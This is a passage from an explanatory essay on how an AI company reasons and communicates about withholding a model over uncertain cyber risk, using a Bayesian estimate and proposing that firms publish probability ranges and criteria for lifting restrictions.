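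The objection is weaker against what OpenAI did in August, because OpenAI had some evidence of danger, although not enough to establish it. Suppose OpenAI thought before the tests that there was a 5% chance Astra had critical abilities, and the results were four times as likely if Astra had those abilities as if it did not. OpenAI's estimate should then have risen to about 17%. A sharp rise in test scores is evidence, though less direct than a working attack on a well-defended system.

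*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI had gone further in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cyber risk, without needing test results for each one. This precaution did not require believing that every model posed that risk, because recent models had been improving quickly and preparing safeguards early costs less than withholding a model.

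Precautions can still mislead people about what a company believes. When OpenAI announced its August decision, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the words "cannot rule out" but also called "critical" a designation, which OpenAI did not give the model until September. A reader who missed the difference would have thought that OpenAI had already determined that the model was critical, when it was still investigating.

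A company could reduce this confusion by giving its probability, or at least a range, and by saying which results would lead it to lift the restrictions. Suppose it said, "We think there is a 10% to 30% chance that the model has this ability, and we will decide after three weeks of expert testing." Defenders would then know how long they may have to wait, and critics could check the company's actions against its statement if the restrictions remained after three weeks.
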